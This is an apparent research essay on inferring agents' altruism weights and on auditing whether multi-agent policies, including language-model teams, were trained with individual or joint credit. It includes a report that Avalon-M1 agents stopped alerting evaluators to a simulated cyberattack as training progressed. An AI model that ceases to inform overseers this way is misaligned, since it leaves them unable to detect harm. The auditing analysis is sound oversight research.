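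Cook 1 doesn't mind working. Perhaps it gets 1 point for soup and has λ = 0, or it gets nothing for soup and has λ = 1. Soup is worth 1 point to it in both cases, with either partner. If λ = 1, it also counts its partner's penalty for working, but it can't influence how often its partner works. It therefore works 97% of the time with cook 2 and 95% of the time with cook 3, whichever explanation is true. The other cooks are selfish, so their behaviour doesn't depend on cook 1's reward. We therefore can't tell from any pairing of these three cooks whether cook 1's λ is 0 or 1.

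The theorem can fail even when the partners aren't selfish. Suppose all three cooks want only soup but place different weights on one another's rewards. If we halve everyone's reward for soup and replace each λ with 2λ + 1, soup is still worth the same to a cook in a pair, because (1 + 2λ + 1)/2 = 1 + λ. The proof doesn't cover this case because it changes only one agent's λ.

Both counterexamples depend on agents that share the same goal, and the theorem's conclusion remains plausible for groups whose goals differ enough, like the two partners of the onion cook. To recover λ, an auditor therefore needs partners with different goals, but the rank condition only requires that their behaviour lead to different states.

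### Two ways to estimate the level

Villin and Dimitrakakis developed two Bayesian estimators for finite data. Both start with a prior probability for each possible reward function and altruism level, then use the demonstrations to update these probabilities into a posterior. The prior for altruism is uniform from −5 to 5, and the prior for the reward in each state is a bell curve. Both estimators average over a range of values for β instead of assuming one.

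The direct reward posterior calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each candidate set of rewards and altruism levels. For each candidate, it computes the quantal response equilibrium of each group and multiplies the probabilities of the actions the agents took. This extends the likelihood method for known rewards to search over the rewards as well. The method is slow because it must compute a new equilibrium for every candidate.

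The direct method's likelihood can also be ambiguous. Both papers on equilibria treat the quantal response equilibrium as unique, but this holds only if agents make enough errors. In Freihaut and Ramponi's stag hunt, two players with β = 5 can settle on the stag almost every time, or on the hare, choosing the stag only 0.8% of the time. The payoffs are identical in both cases, so the likelihood depends on which equilibrium the method's program finds.

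The policy-oriented posterior avoids computing equilibria:

1. For each group, draw many policies that could plausibly have produced the demonstrations, without considering rewards.
2. For a candidate set of rewards and altruism levels, compute each agent's soft response to the others' policies, which is how it would choose if those policies stayed fixed.
3. Measure the KL divergence between each agent's policy and its soft response, add it up over all states, and take the largest total among the agents. This is the policy stability gap.
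4. Multiply the candidate's prior probability by exp(−c × gap), where c sets how strongly to penalise departures from equilibrium.

The gap is zero if every agent is choosing softly given the others, whichever equilibrium they have reached. Villin and Dimitrakakis also tried a second gap, which measures how much value an agent could gain by switching to its best response.

### How accurate the estimates were

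The main test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four agents with random altruism levels between −5 and 5 formed four different groups of three. Each method received 200 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four, so methods using several groups had no more data than those using one. The table gives the mean squared error for the altruism level, scaled so that random guessing has an expected error of 1.

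| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented posterior, policy stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-oriented posterior, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct reward posterior | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Inverse Q-learning (Haynam and colleagues) | not tested | 0.855 |
| Adversarial IRL (Yu and colleagues) | not tested | 3.313 |

If random guessing means picking a level uniformly from −5 to 5, always answering 0 would score 0.5. Under the same assumption, an error of 0.024 means the estimated altruism level is typically off by 0.63, or 0.32 in λ. That is precise enough to distinguish a strongly altruistic agent from a selfish one, but often not to distinguish λ = 0.3 from λ = 0.

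The comparison with the two older methods is less informative than it looks. Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted both to their reward model but didn't extend them to several groups, so the fair comparison is with the one-group column. A method would have to place most agents near the wrong end of the scale to score 3.313, and that result may be due more to the adaptation than to the original method.

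The direct method's error of 0.059 with a single group is surprising, because a selfish explanation should always fit one group. The result is probably due in part to the researchers limiting each agent's own reward to values between 0 and 1. An agent with an altruism level of −5 can value states anywhere from −5 to 1, and a selfish agent whose rewards must stay between 0 and 1 often can't imitate it. The prior also contributed a good deal. When the researchers made it much narrower or much wider, both estimators did poorly, and with an almost uniform prior their reward estimates were no better than guesses. Someone auditing a real policy won't know the range of its rewards.

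The direct method took about 1 hour and 43 minutes per game with four groups, while the policy-oriented method with the stability gap took 6.4 minutes. Villin and Dimitrakakis so used only the faster method in a kitchen based on Overcooked, where three chefs worked in pairs. One chef valued delivering soup, another valued cooking it, and the third valued both. All three were slightly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. The error in the estimated altruism level was 0.008 with three pairs and 0.076 with one pair.

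The error of 0.008 is less impressive than it sounds because the true levels covered only a small part of the range that the estimator considered. If random guesses again come from −5 to 5, this error means a typical miss of at least 0.26, which is more than the width of the interval that contained the true levels. Always answering 0 would then have been more accurate. The improvement from 0.076 to 0.008 shows that extra pairs ruled out levels that were far off, but it doesn't show that the method could tell a mildly spiteful chef from a selfish one.

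The kitchen gives better evidence about the chefs' own rewards. The error in the recovered rewards fell from 0.225 with one pair to 0.016 with three. The researchers then built artificial partners that maximised the recovered rewards with a new altruism level. With rewards from three pairs, a partner designed to be more altruistic helped its human-like colleague more, almost as much as a partner given the true rewards. With rewards from inverse Q-learning, raising the intended altruism did not help the colleague and sometimes hurt it.

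The demonstrations in all of these experiments came from exact equilibria, computed with a table entry for every state, rather than from learned policies. Haynam and colleagues used trained networks but had no λ to recover, so none of these studies shows that the method can recover a known λ from a neural network.

### Human drivers

In their driving study, Schwarting and colleagues had already applied a simpler version of the idea to people. They modelled traffic as a game in which each driver responds to the others, and estimated each driver's angle while keeping the reward functions learned from human driving fixed. Including the angle reduced errors in predicting drivers' trajectories by 25%.

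A self-driving car needs better predictions, but they don't establish that the angle measures regard for others. Suppose that by leaving a gap, a typical driver loses 1 point and the merging driver gains 2. Someone who leaves the gap appears to have a λ of at least 0.5. But if this driver is in no hurry and loses only 0.1 points, a λ of 0.05 is enough. A reward function learned from many drivers doesn't capture this difference, so patience will look like altruism. The estimate also can't be checked against people's true angles, which are unknown. The simulated merge, with a true angle of 80°, tested the estimate only for a car that followed the model.

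### Copies of one policy

Regrouping is least useful for a policy that works alongside copies of itself. Swapping one copy for another leaves every partner's policy unchanged, so tables T_a and T_a′ are identical. The matrix then contains the same columns twice, so its rank can't exceed the number of states. In the kitchen with 3,420 states, the rank would be at most 3,420, but the condition requires 6,839.

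The auditor could pair the policy with different partners, such as scripted ones whose rewards the auditor has chosen. But the theorem assumes that the policy responds softly to each partner, and a frozen policy has learned to respond only to the partners it trained with. Suppose the onion cook trained only with cook 2 and can't observe who its partner is. Paired with cook 3, who has no use for onions, it still passes them 73% of the time. The log-odds are 1.0 in both pairs, so the auditor estimates e = 1 and λ = 0, whatever weight the training used. The auditor therefore can't distinguish a habit learned through concern for a partner from a selfish taste for passing onions. The policy stability gap doesn't correct this, because a selfish agent that enjoys passing onions fits both pairs without any gap.

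Training the policy further with each new partner would let it adapt, but could also change λ. The method would work better with a policy that can infer during an episode what its partner wants. Wu and colleagues model such agents by giving each agent a changing belief about its teammate's goals. The auditor would then have to estimate these beliefs too, and the Explorer's results show how much an inferred motive can depend on them.

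Policies that trained with many partners are also better candidates. For example, the agents in McKee and colleagues' populations met many different groups. But an agent that could neither recognise its partners nor work out what they wanted would have learned one response to the whole population.

Shared parameters don't always rule out regrouping. The heroes in Dota 2 have different abilities, so changing the line-up changes what the teammates do. Different line-ups could therefore satisfy the rank condition if the network had learned to play well with each. The obstacle is that Dota 2 has far too many states to list in a table. Villin and Dimitrakakis chose the 3,420-state kitchen because it was the largest that fitted into their graphics card's memory.

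## Telling individual-credit from joint-credit training

Individual credit pushes a policy towards λ = 0 and joint credit towards λ = 1, so an auditor can check which one a developer used by seeing which value better fits the finished policy. The auditor needs choices where the two values predict different behaviour and the agent can't expect anything in return for helping others.

Suppose an agent can give up 1 point so that an anonymous stranger gains 3. Under soft choice, the log-odds of helping are

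β × (−1 + 3λ).

With β = 1, an agent trained with individual credit (λ = 0) has log-odds of helping of −1, so it helps with probability 0.27. An agent trained with joint credit (λ = 1) has log-odds of 2 and helps with probability 0.88.

### How many choices the test needs

Each time the agent helps, the odds in favour of joint credit are multiplied by 0.88/0.27, or about 3.3, and each refusal divides them by 0.73/0.12, or about 6.1. The evidence favours neither kind of training when the agent helps about 60% of the time. The binomial distribution gives the smallest number of independent choices needed to keep both kinds of error below a chosen rate.

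| Highest acceptable error | Choices | Conclude joint credit if the agent helps at least | Error if the truth is individual credit | Error if the truth is joint credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 4 times | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 12 | 8 times | 0.46% | 0.92% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 12 times | 0.099% | 0.091% |

These small numbers depend on β. At β = 0.2, the two probabilities are 0.45 and 0.60, and the auditor needs about 120 choices to reach an error rate of 5%. At β = 5, a single choice is enough. If the auditor doesn't know β, the safest dividing line is 50%, because the log-odds are −β at λ = 0 and 2β at λ = 1. A second menu, in which the agent's sacrifice brings the stranger nothing, helps detect a policy that always picks the option labelled as helpful, because the agent is predicted to refuse there at both values of λ.

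The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent. If a language model tends to pick whichever option comes first, and being first adds 2 to an option's log-odds, a selfish model helps 73% of the time when helping is listed first. Repeating the same question a thousand times would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer, so varying the order and wording matters more than adding repetitions.

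Some policies fit neither hypothesis. A Dota 2 hero trained with a team spirit of 0.8 has a λ of 0.44 towards its teammates. At β = 1, it would help a teammate in this choice about 58% of the time, which is close to the dividing line. An auditor who considers only λ = 0 and λ = 1 would have to assign it to one of the two groups.

### Training methods that produce a misleading weight

Even an exact measurement of λ wouldn't prove how the developer assigned credit, because small details of the training update can change the λ a policy learns.

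The first case arises when all agents share parameters. Suppose a developer wants to raise only the first agent's return, and multiplies the gradients of every agent's actions by that return:

Σ_j E[ ∇ log π(a_j | o_j) × R_1 ].

This is the full derivative of the first agent's expected return, since changing the network changes all the copies at once. In a symmetric game, swapping agents 1 and j changes nothing, so the effect of agent j's actions on R_1 equals the effect of agent 1's actions on R_j. Replacing each term with its mirror image gives

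E[ ∇ log π(a_1 | o_1) × (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n) ],

which is one agent's share of the joint-credit update. The policy learns λ = 1 although the code contains only one agent's return.

In the two-player public-good game, individual credit leads to an effort of x = 2 and joint credit to x = 4. If the derivative includes the copy, both efforts move together and each player earns 4x − x²/2, which is highest at x = 4, the same effort as under joint credit.

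The equivalence holds only if the agents are symmetric. If the first agent is a manager and the others are its assistants, the same update trains the assistants to increase the manager's return and ignore their own.

The second case produces spite. To reduce noise, a developer might subtract the average return of all the agents in the same episode from each agent's return. The score for agent i is then

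R_i − (R_1 + … + R_n)/n = ((n − 1)/n) × [ R_i − (sum of the other agents' returns)/(n − 1) ].

The factor in front only changes the step size. The expression in brackets corresponds to λ = −1/(n − 1). A baseline is harmless if it doesn't depend on the agent's action, but this average includes every return that the action affected.

With two agents, the weight is −1. At β = 1, an agent with this weight would refuse to give up 1 point for the stranger's 3 about 98% of the time. In Coins, it would give up a point to make its partner lose 2. An auditor who measured such a policy would be unlikely to guess that the developer had started from individual credit. With five agents the weight is −0.25, and in large groups it approaches zero.

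Averaging over many attempts at the same task mostly removes the problem. If the baseline pools all n agents' returns from K independent attempts, an agent's action affects only the returns from the attempt in which it was taken, and the weight on each other agent becomes −1/(Kn − 1). With 16 attempts and two agents, it is −0.03. A baseline that averages only the same agent's returns across attempts adds no weight on the others.

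The word "individual" is a third source of confusion. Some methods credit each agent with its own contribution, calculated as the team's total return minus what the total would have been without that agent. The subtracted total doesn't depend on what the agent did, so it works as a baseline. Subtracting it reduces noise but leaves the average update the same as under joint credit, so the policy still learns λ = 1 even though each agent gets its own score.

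### Reward schemes in recent language-model systems

Few developers of language-model teams use either rule in its pure form. According to the survey by Zarov and colleagues, Kimi K2.5's developers froze the subagents to avoid ambiguous credit and unstable training, so any weight those subagents place on other agents' rewards comes from earlier training.

The survey describes DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's reward as a team reward with a collaboration bonus and a latency penalty. It doesn't specify how the developers divided credit, since a bonus can go to the whole team or only to the agent that collaborated. An individual bonus could make a purely selfish agent look helpful. With λ = 0 and β = 1, an agent that earns 2 points for any helpful act and loses 1 by performing it helps with probability 0.73. That probability is the same whether the other agent gains 3 points or nothing, so an auditor can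 detect the bonus by varying the other agent's gain.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a system in which one model plays every member of a team. The members hold different information and talk before each gives a private answer. Training gives the model separate rewards for sharing information, requesting it and answering privately, and applies each reward to the part of the response that earned it. This resembles individual credit, but it directly rewards the model for telling its teammates something useful. A model that shares information generously would therefore be only weak evidence that the developer had summed the teammates' returns.

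*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) mixes the two ideas in another way. A main agent delegates research to subagents and writes the final answer. A judge model compares that answer with a reference, and its yes or no becomes the reward for the whole team. The same judge model separately labels each subagent's report by its potential usefulness for the research, whether or not the main agent used it. The labels determine how the team's reward reaches the subagents, but they never change the reward itself.

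No member of that team has a private payoff. If every agent's return is the same number, joint credit only multiplies the individual-credit update by n. An auditor then can't tell the two kinds of training apart, even in principle, for the same reason that λ can't be measured in common-interest games. Filtering the score by usefulness can change which subagents learn from an episode, but it doesn't give them rewards of their own.

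### Preferences from pretraining

A game-playing network usually starts from random weights, so any regard for others must come from its training in the game. Language models start with social preferences from human text and earlier fine-tuning. Before Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o to be selfish, it cooperated in at least 90% of runs after the other player had cooperated. It would probably have counted as jointly trained on the 12-choice test before any multi-agent training.

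The auditor therefore needs a measurement from before reinforcement learning as well as one from after it. The argument for comparing the two is clearest when the developer penalises departures from the original model, as *Verifiable Information Rewards* and many other projects do. Suppose training maximises the expected score minus κ times the KL divergence from the original policy. For a single decision between two actions, the best policy satisfies

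log-odds after = log-odds before + (score difference)/κ.

When helping lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3, the score difference between helping and not helping is −1 under individual credit and 2 under joint credit. Suppose the original model helps 70% of the time.

| Strength of the penalty (κ) | Before training | After individual credit | After joint credit |
|---|---|---|---|
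| 1 | 70% | 46% | 95% |
| 5 | 70% | 66% | 78% |

With the stronger penalty, both trained models help more than 60% of the time, and the original test would class both as jointly trained. But the log-odds of helping fall by 0.2 under individual credit and rise by 0.4 under joint credit. An auditor needs about 150 choices to tell a helping rate of 66% from one of 78% with a 5% error rate, unless they can read the log-odds directly from the model.

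However, training can change how often a model helps without changing λ. If training only makes a model with λ = 0.5 more decisive, raising β from 1 to 3, its helping rate rises from 62% to 82% although its weight on the stranger stays the same. To tell whether λ changed, the auditor has to vary both payoffs before and after training and compare the two ratios of slopes.

Even a real change in λ could come from the tasks rather than the credit rule. A model trained for weeks on trading simulations may become more cautious or more competitive under any credit rule. Only a comparison run with the same starting model and tasks, but individual credit, can separate the two effects. The auditor subtracts the change in the comparison run from the change in the joint-credit run and attributes the difference to the credit rule.

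### What the Avalon-M1 experiments show

Avalon-M1-Mini is a useful case because its developers published the credit rule and tested the model in games outside its training. They fine-tuned a base model pretrained by NVIDIA on 38,374 examples from another language model, GLM-5.2. They then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning across 147 environments, from software projects to betting simulations.

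The algorithm used joint credit with shared parameters, and in most environments it compared attempts at a task in groups of 16. About a fifth of the attempts involved a single agent, so individual and joint credit were the same for them. The multi-agent attempts supplied around 90% of the training tokens.

Zarov and colleagues also gave the agents reasons to work as a team. They penalised attempts in which the chief executive hired fewer specialists than it was allowed. They cut off each attempt after a time limit that rose from two hours to just over five, so agents could earn more reward before the deadline by working in parallel.

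The average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training tasks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. At the end of training, a team with up to eight specialists beat a single copy of the model on 12 of the 16, and its average across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. Much of this gain came from the extra computation. A single agent made to produce as many tokens as the team recovered about four fifths of the gain on the benchmarks where the team did better and the researchers could run the comparison. The team had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching similar scores in about a third of the estimated time.

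These results show that joint credit can train a useful team of language models, but not that the agents care about one another's rewards. The growth in offers of help during training isn't evidence about λ either. Every agent's score included the whole team's reward, so helping a teammate was the best strategy even for an agent that cared only about its own score.

The games outside training could have been more informative, and one result in the public goods game is close to a direct test. Contributing in the last round can't influence later play, but an agent with λ = 1 should still do it. Nobody contributed in the last round in 23% of runs at training step 100, and in 71% of runs from step 150 onwards.

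An auditor who relied on last rounds would therefore have concluded that most groups from the later checkpoints were made up of agents with a low λ, and would have wrongly guessed individual credit. The most likely explanation is that the credit rule shaped how the model behaves in its training tasks, while other influences determined its behaviour in token games. This is a serious problem for any test that uses unfamiliar games to identify the training signal.

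Results from three further games are mixed. In a fishing game, the agents requested 1.00 to 1.06 times the sustainable catch at every checkpoint, and the stock never collapsed. Selfish agents who expect to keep fishing also have a reason to limit their catch.

In a game with two rival teams, the share of tokens that agents spent against the other team fell from 56% at step 50 to about 2% at steps 150–165, then rose to 10–12%. The agents kept most of the tokens they no longer spent this way or gave them to their own team. A common pool that benefited all eight agents never received more than 1%. If a token creates more total value in the pool than when the agent keeps it, as is usual for such pools, an agent that weighted everyone equally would have contributed to it.

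The third game comes closest to a sacrifice with no return. Eight crew members share too little air, and two have to leave and die so that the other six can live. In all 270 runs up to step 190, enough of them left in time. In 2 of the 30 runs at step 200, the crew drew lots, most of those chosen declined to go, and the air ran out. Sacrifice was already common at step 50, so these results are not evidence that joint training produced it. A language model may also respond very differently to a death in a story than to a loss of reward.

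Joint credit gives an agent no reason to value anyone whose return is not part of the summed reward. The oversight tests are consistent with this. In a simulated cyberattack, agents from every checkpoint refused to take part, but the share of runs in which one of them alerted the evaluators fell from 77% at step 50 to zero at the end of training. Zarov and colleagues suggest this happened because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, but they did not test this explanation. An auditor should measure λ separately for teammates and for strangers.

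Avalon-M1 includes tests of cooperation outside the training tasks, but they can't isolate the effect of joint credit. The published series starts at step 50, with no measurement from before reinforcement learning. Contributions to the public good were about the same at step 50 and step 200 (49% and 51%), despite large swings in between. The study also has no run with individual credit, and Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining may have shaped the roles their agents adopted.

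### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would train many policies, varying only the credit rule, and then test whether someone who hasn't been told which rule each policy was trained with can identify it.

The training game needs to give each agent its own reward and let its actions affect its partner's reward. A modified version of Coins would work if the gain from each coin and the harm to the partner varied from episode to episode and appeared on the screen. The policy would then have a reason to learn how the two payoffs trade off, and an auditor could vary them later. Every run would use the same network, learning rate, exploration setting and number of episodes, and each credit rule would start from the same set of initial weights.

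Joint credit usually gives larger and noisier scores than individual credit, and either difference could spoil the match, so the researchers should rescale the scores to the same spread. They should also include a control in which each agent's score is its own return plus the other agents' returns from an unrelated episode. The unrelated returns add about as much noise as joint credit does, but the agent's action can't affect them, so the control still trains λ = 0. If an auditor mistakes the control policies for jointly trained ones, the method is detecting noise.

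The researchers would train policies at λ = 0, λ = 1 and intermediate values such as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The intermediate runs would show how an estimate relates to the true coefficient. A method might give estimates of 0.2 for policies trained at 0 and 0.5 for policies trained at 1. It would measure λ poorly, but a threshold of 0.35 could still separate the two regimes. Saved checkpoints would show how long policies must train before each method's estimate becomes reliable, since the two regimes can look alike when training is unfinished.

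The tests should include partners and games that the policies did not encounter in training. The new partners could include scripted players and policies from other training runs, which would also avoid pairing a policy with copies of itself. The new games would keep the same controls and display payoffs the same way, but change the layout and which action is helpful. The Avalon-M1 results make the new games essential, because a method that works in the training game may fail outside it.

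A second group, the auditors, would then receive the policies in random order, without labels. They would set their thresholds using one set of runs and classify a separate set, applying each method on its own. For every method, the researchers would report how often individual-credit policies were misclassified as joint-credit, and the reverse. Auditors should also be allowed to mark a policy as unclassifiable, and the researchers should report how often they do.

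Sample size here means the number of training runs, because policies trained under the same rule can differ from one starting point to the next. Even a thousand choices from one policy are little evidence about the rule. If a method classifies 20 runs without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs with no mistakes. Training that many policies is feasible for small games but very expensive for a model like Avalon-M1-Mini.

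The language-model version also needs a measurement of the starting model and a run that trains a single agent on the same tasks. It could begin with a few small models and the two extreme values of λ.

When few models were trained with joint credit, even a method with a low error rate can be wrong in many of the cases where it reports joint credit. Suppose a method misclassifies 5% of the models in each group, and one in ten of the models it examines was trained with joint credit. Out of 1,000 models, it would correctly identify 95 of the 100 jointly trained ones and wrongly label 45 of the other 900 as jointly trained, so only 68% of its findings of joint credit would be correct.

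A brief search found no published study that ran this whole experiment, though one may exist. Several studies contain parts of it. McKee and colleagues trained agents in Coins at the equivalents of λ = 0 and λ = 1, and Wei and colleagues did much the same in Cleanup, with ten runs of each kind. Both teams compared the behaviour of groups whose training they knew, and neither asked anyone to infer the training.

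Mohamed and colleagues came closer to the necessary range of weights. In experiments where agents saw less of their surroundings, they multiplied each learner's social weights by 1/3, 1 and 3. They tried each multiplier with every combination of two learning rates and two exploration settings. They also trained agents with an ordinary algorithm that has no social weights. They then kept the best setting for each kind of learner and reran it from new starting points.

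The final agents could therefore differ in learning rate and exploration as well as in social weight, and stronger exploration usually means a lower β. The tuning runs are better matched because some differ only in social weight, but each setting had only two starting points. If those policies still exist, other researchers could use them for a low-effort pilot in which auditors try to rank them by social weight from behaviour alone.

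### The methods compared

The last column of the table assumes that training used no baseline or bonus that shifts the weight. For language models, each method also needs a measurement from before reinforcement learning.

| Method | Access it needs | What it estimates | When it can separate the regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot and last-round games | A way to run the policy in chosen games | An interval for λ | If the threshold lies between 0 and 1, the policy responds to payoffs and it can't expect anything in return |
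| Allocation questionnaires | A policy that can read the questions | A broad range for λ | If answers change with the payoffs and stay the same under new wording |
| Reward angles | A record of every agent's rewards | How the agents divide rewards | Not on their own, because skill, partners and specialisation also change the angle |
| Counts of helpful acts | Recorded play, and knowledge of who benefits | A bound on λ | If helping costs the agent more than it gets back |
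| Regression on visible payoffs | Control over the payoffs that the policy observes | λ and β | If the two payoffs vary independently and the policy clearly responds to its own |
| Replacing part of an observation | Control over the policy's input, and its action probabilities | Responsiveness to information about another agent | Not on its own, because selfish agents also use such information |
| Opposite beliefs in two copies | Permission to fine-tune the model | The effect of a believed reward, or λ if the auditor also varies beliefs about the model's own reward | Possibly, if both copies absorb the beliefs equally well; untested for λ |
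| Further training with a changed reward | The weights, the environment and a training algorithm | How the new training changes the policy | Rarely, because the result mostly reflects the new credit rule |
| Likelihood fit | Recorded play, the environment and all reward formulas | λ and β | If training has finished and the decisions are varied |
| Gradient method | The weights, recorded play and all rewards | λ | If training has finished, the agent affects others and its actions vary by degree |
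| Inverse reinforcement learning across groups | Recorded play of each agent in at least two groups | λ and the unknown rewards | If partners have different goals and the policy adapts to them |
| Comparison with a matched run | The starting model, the training tasks and enough computing power | The change in λ that credit caused | If the runs differ only in credit and there are enough of them to measure chance variation |
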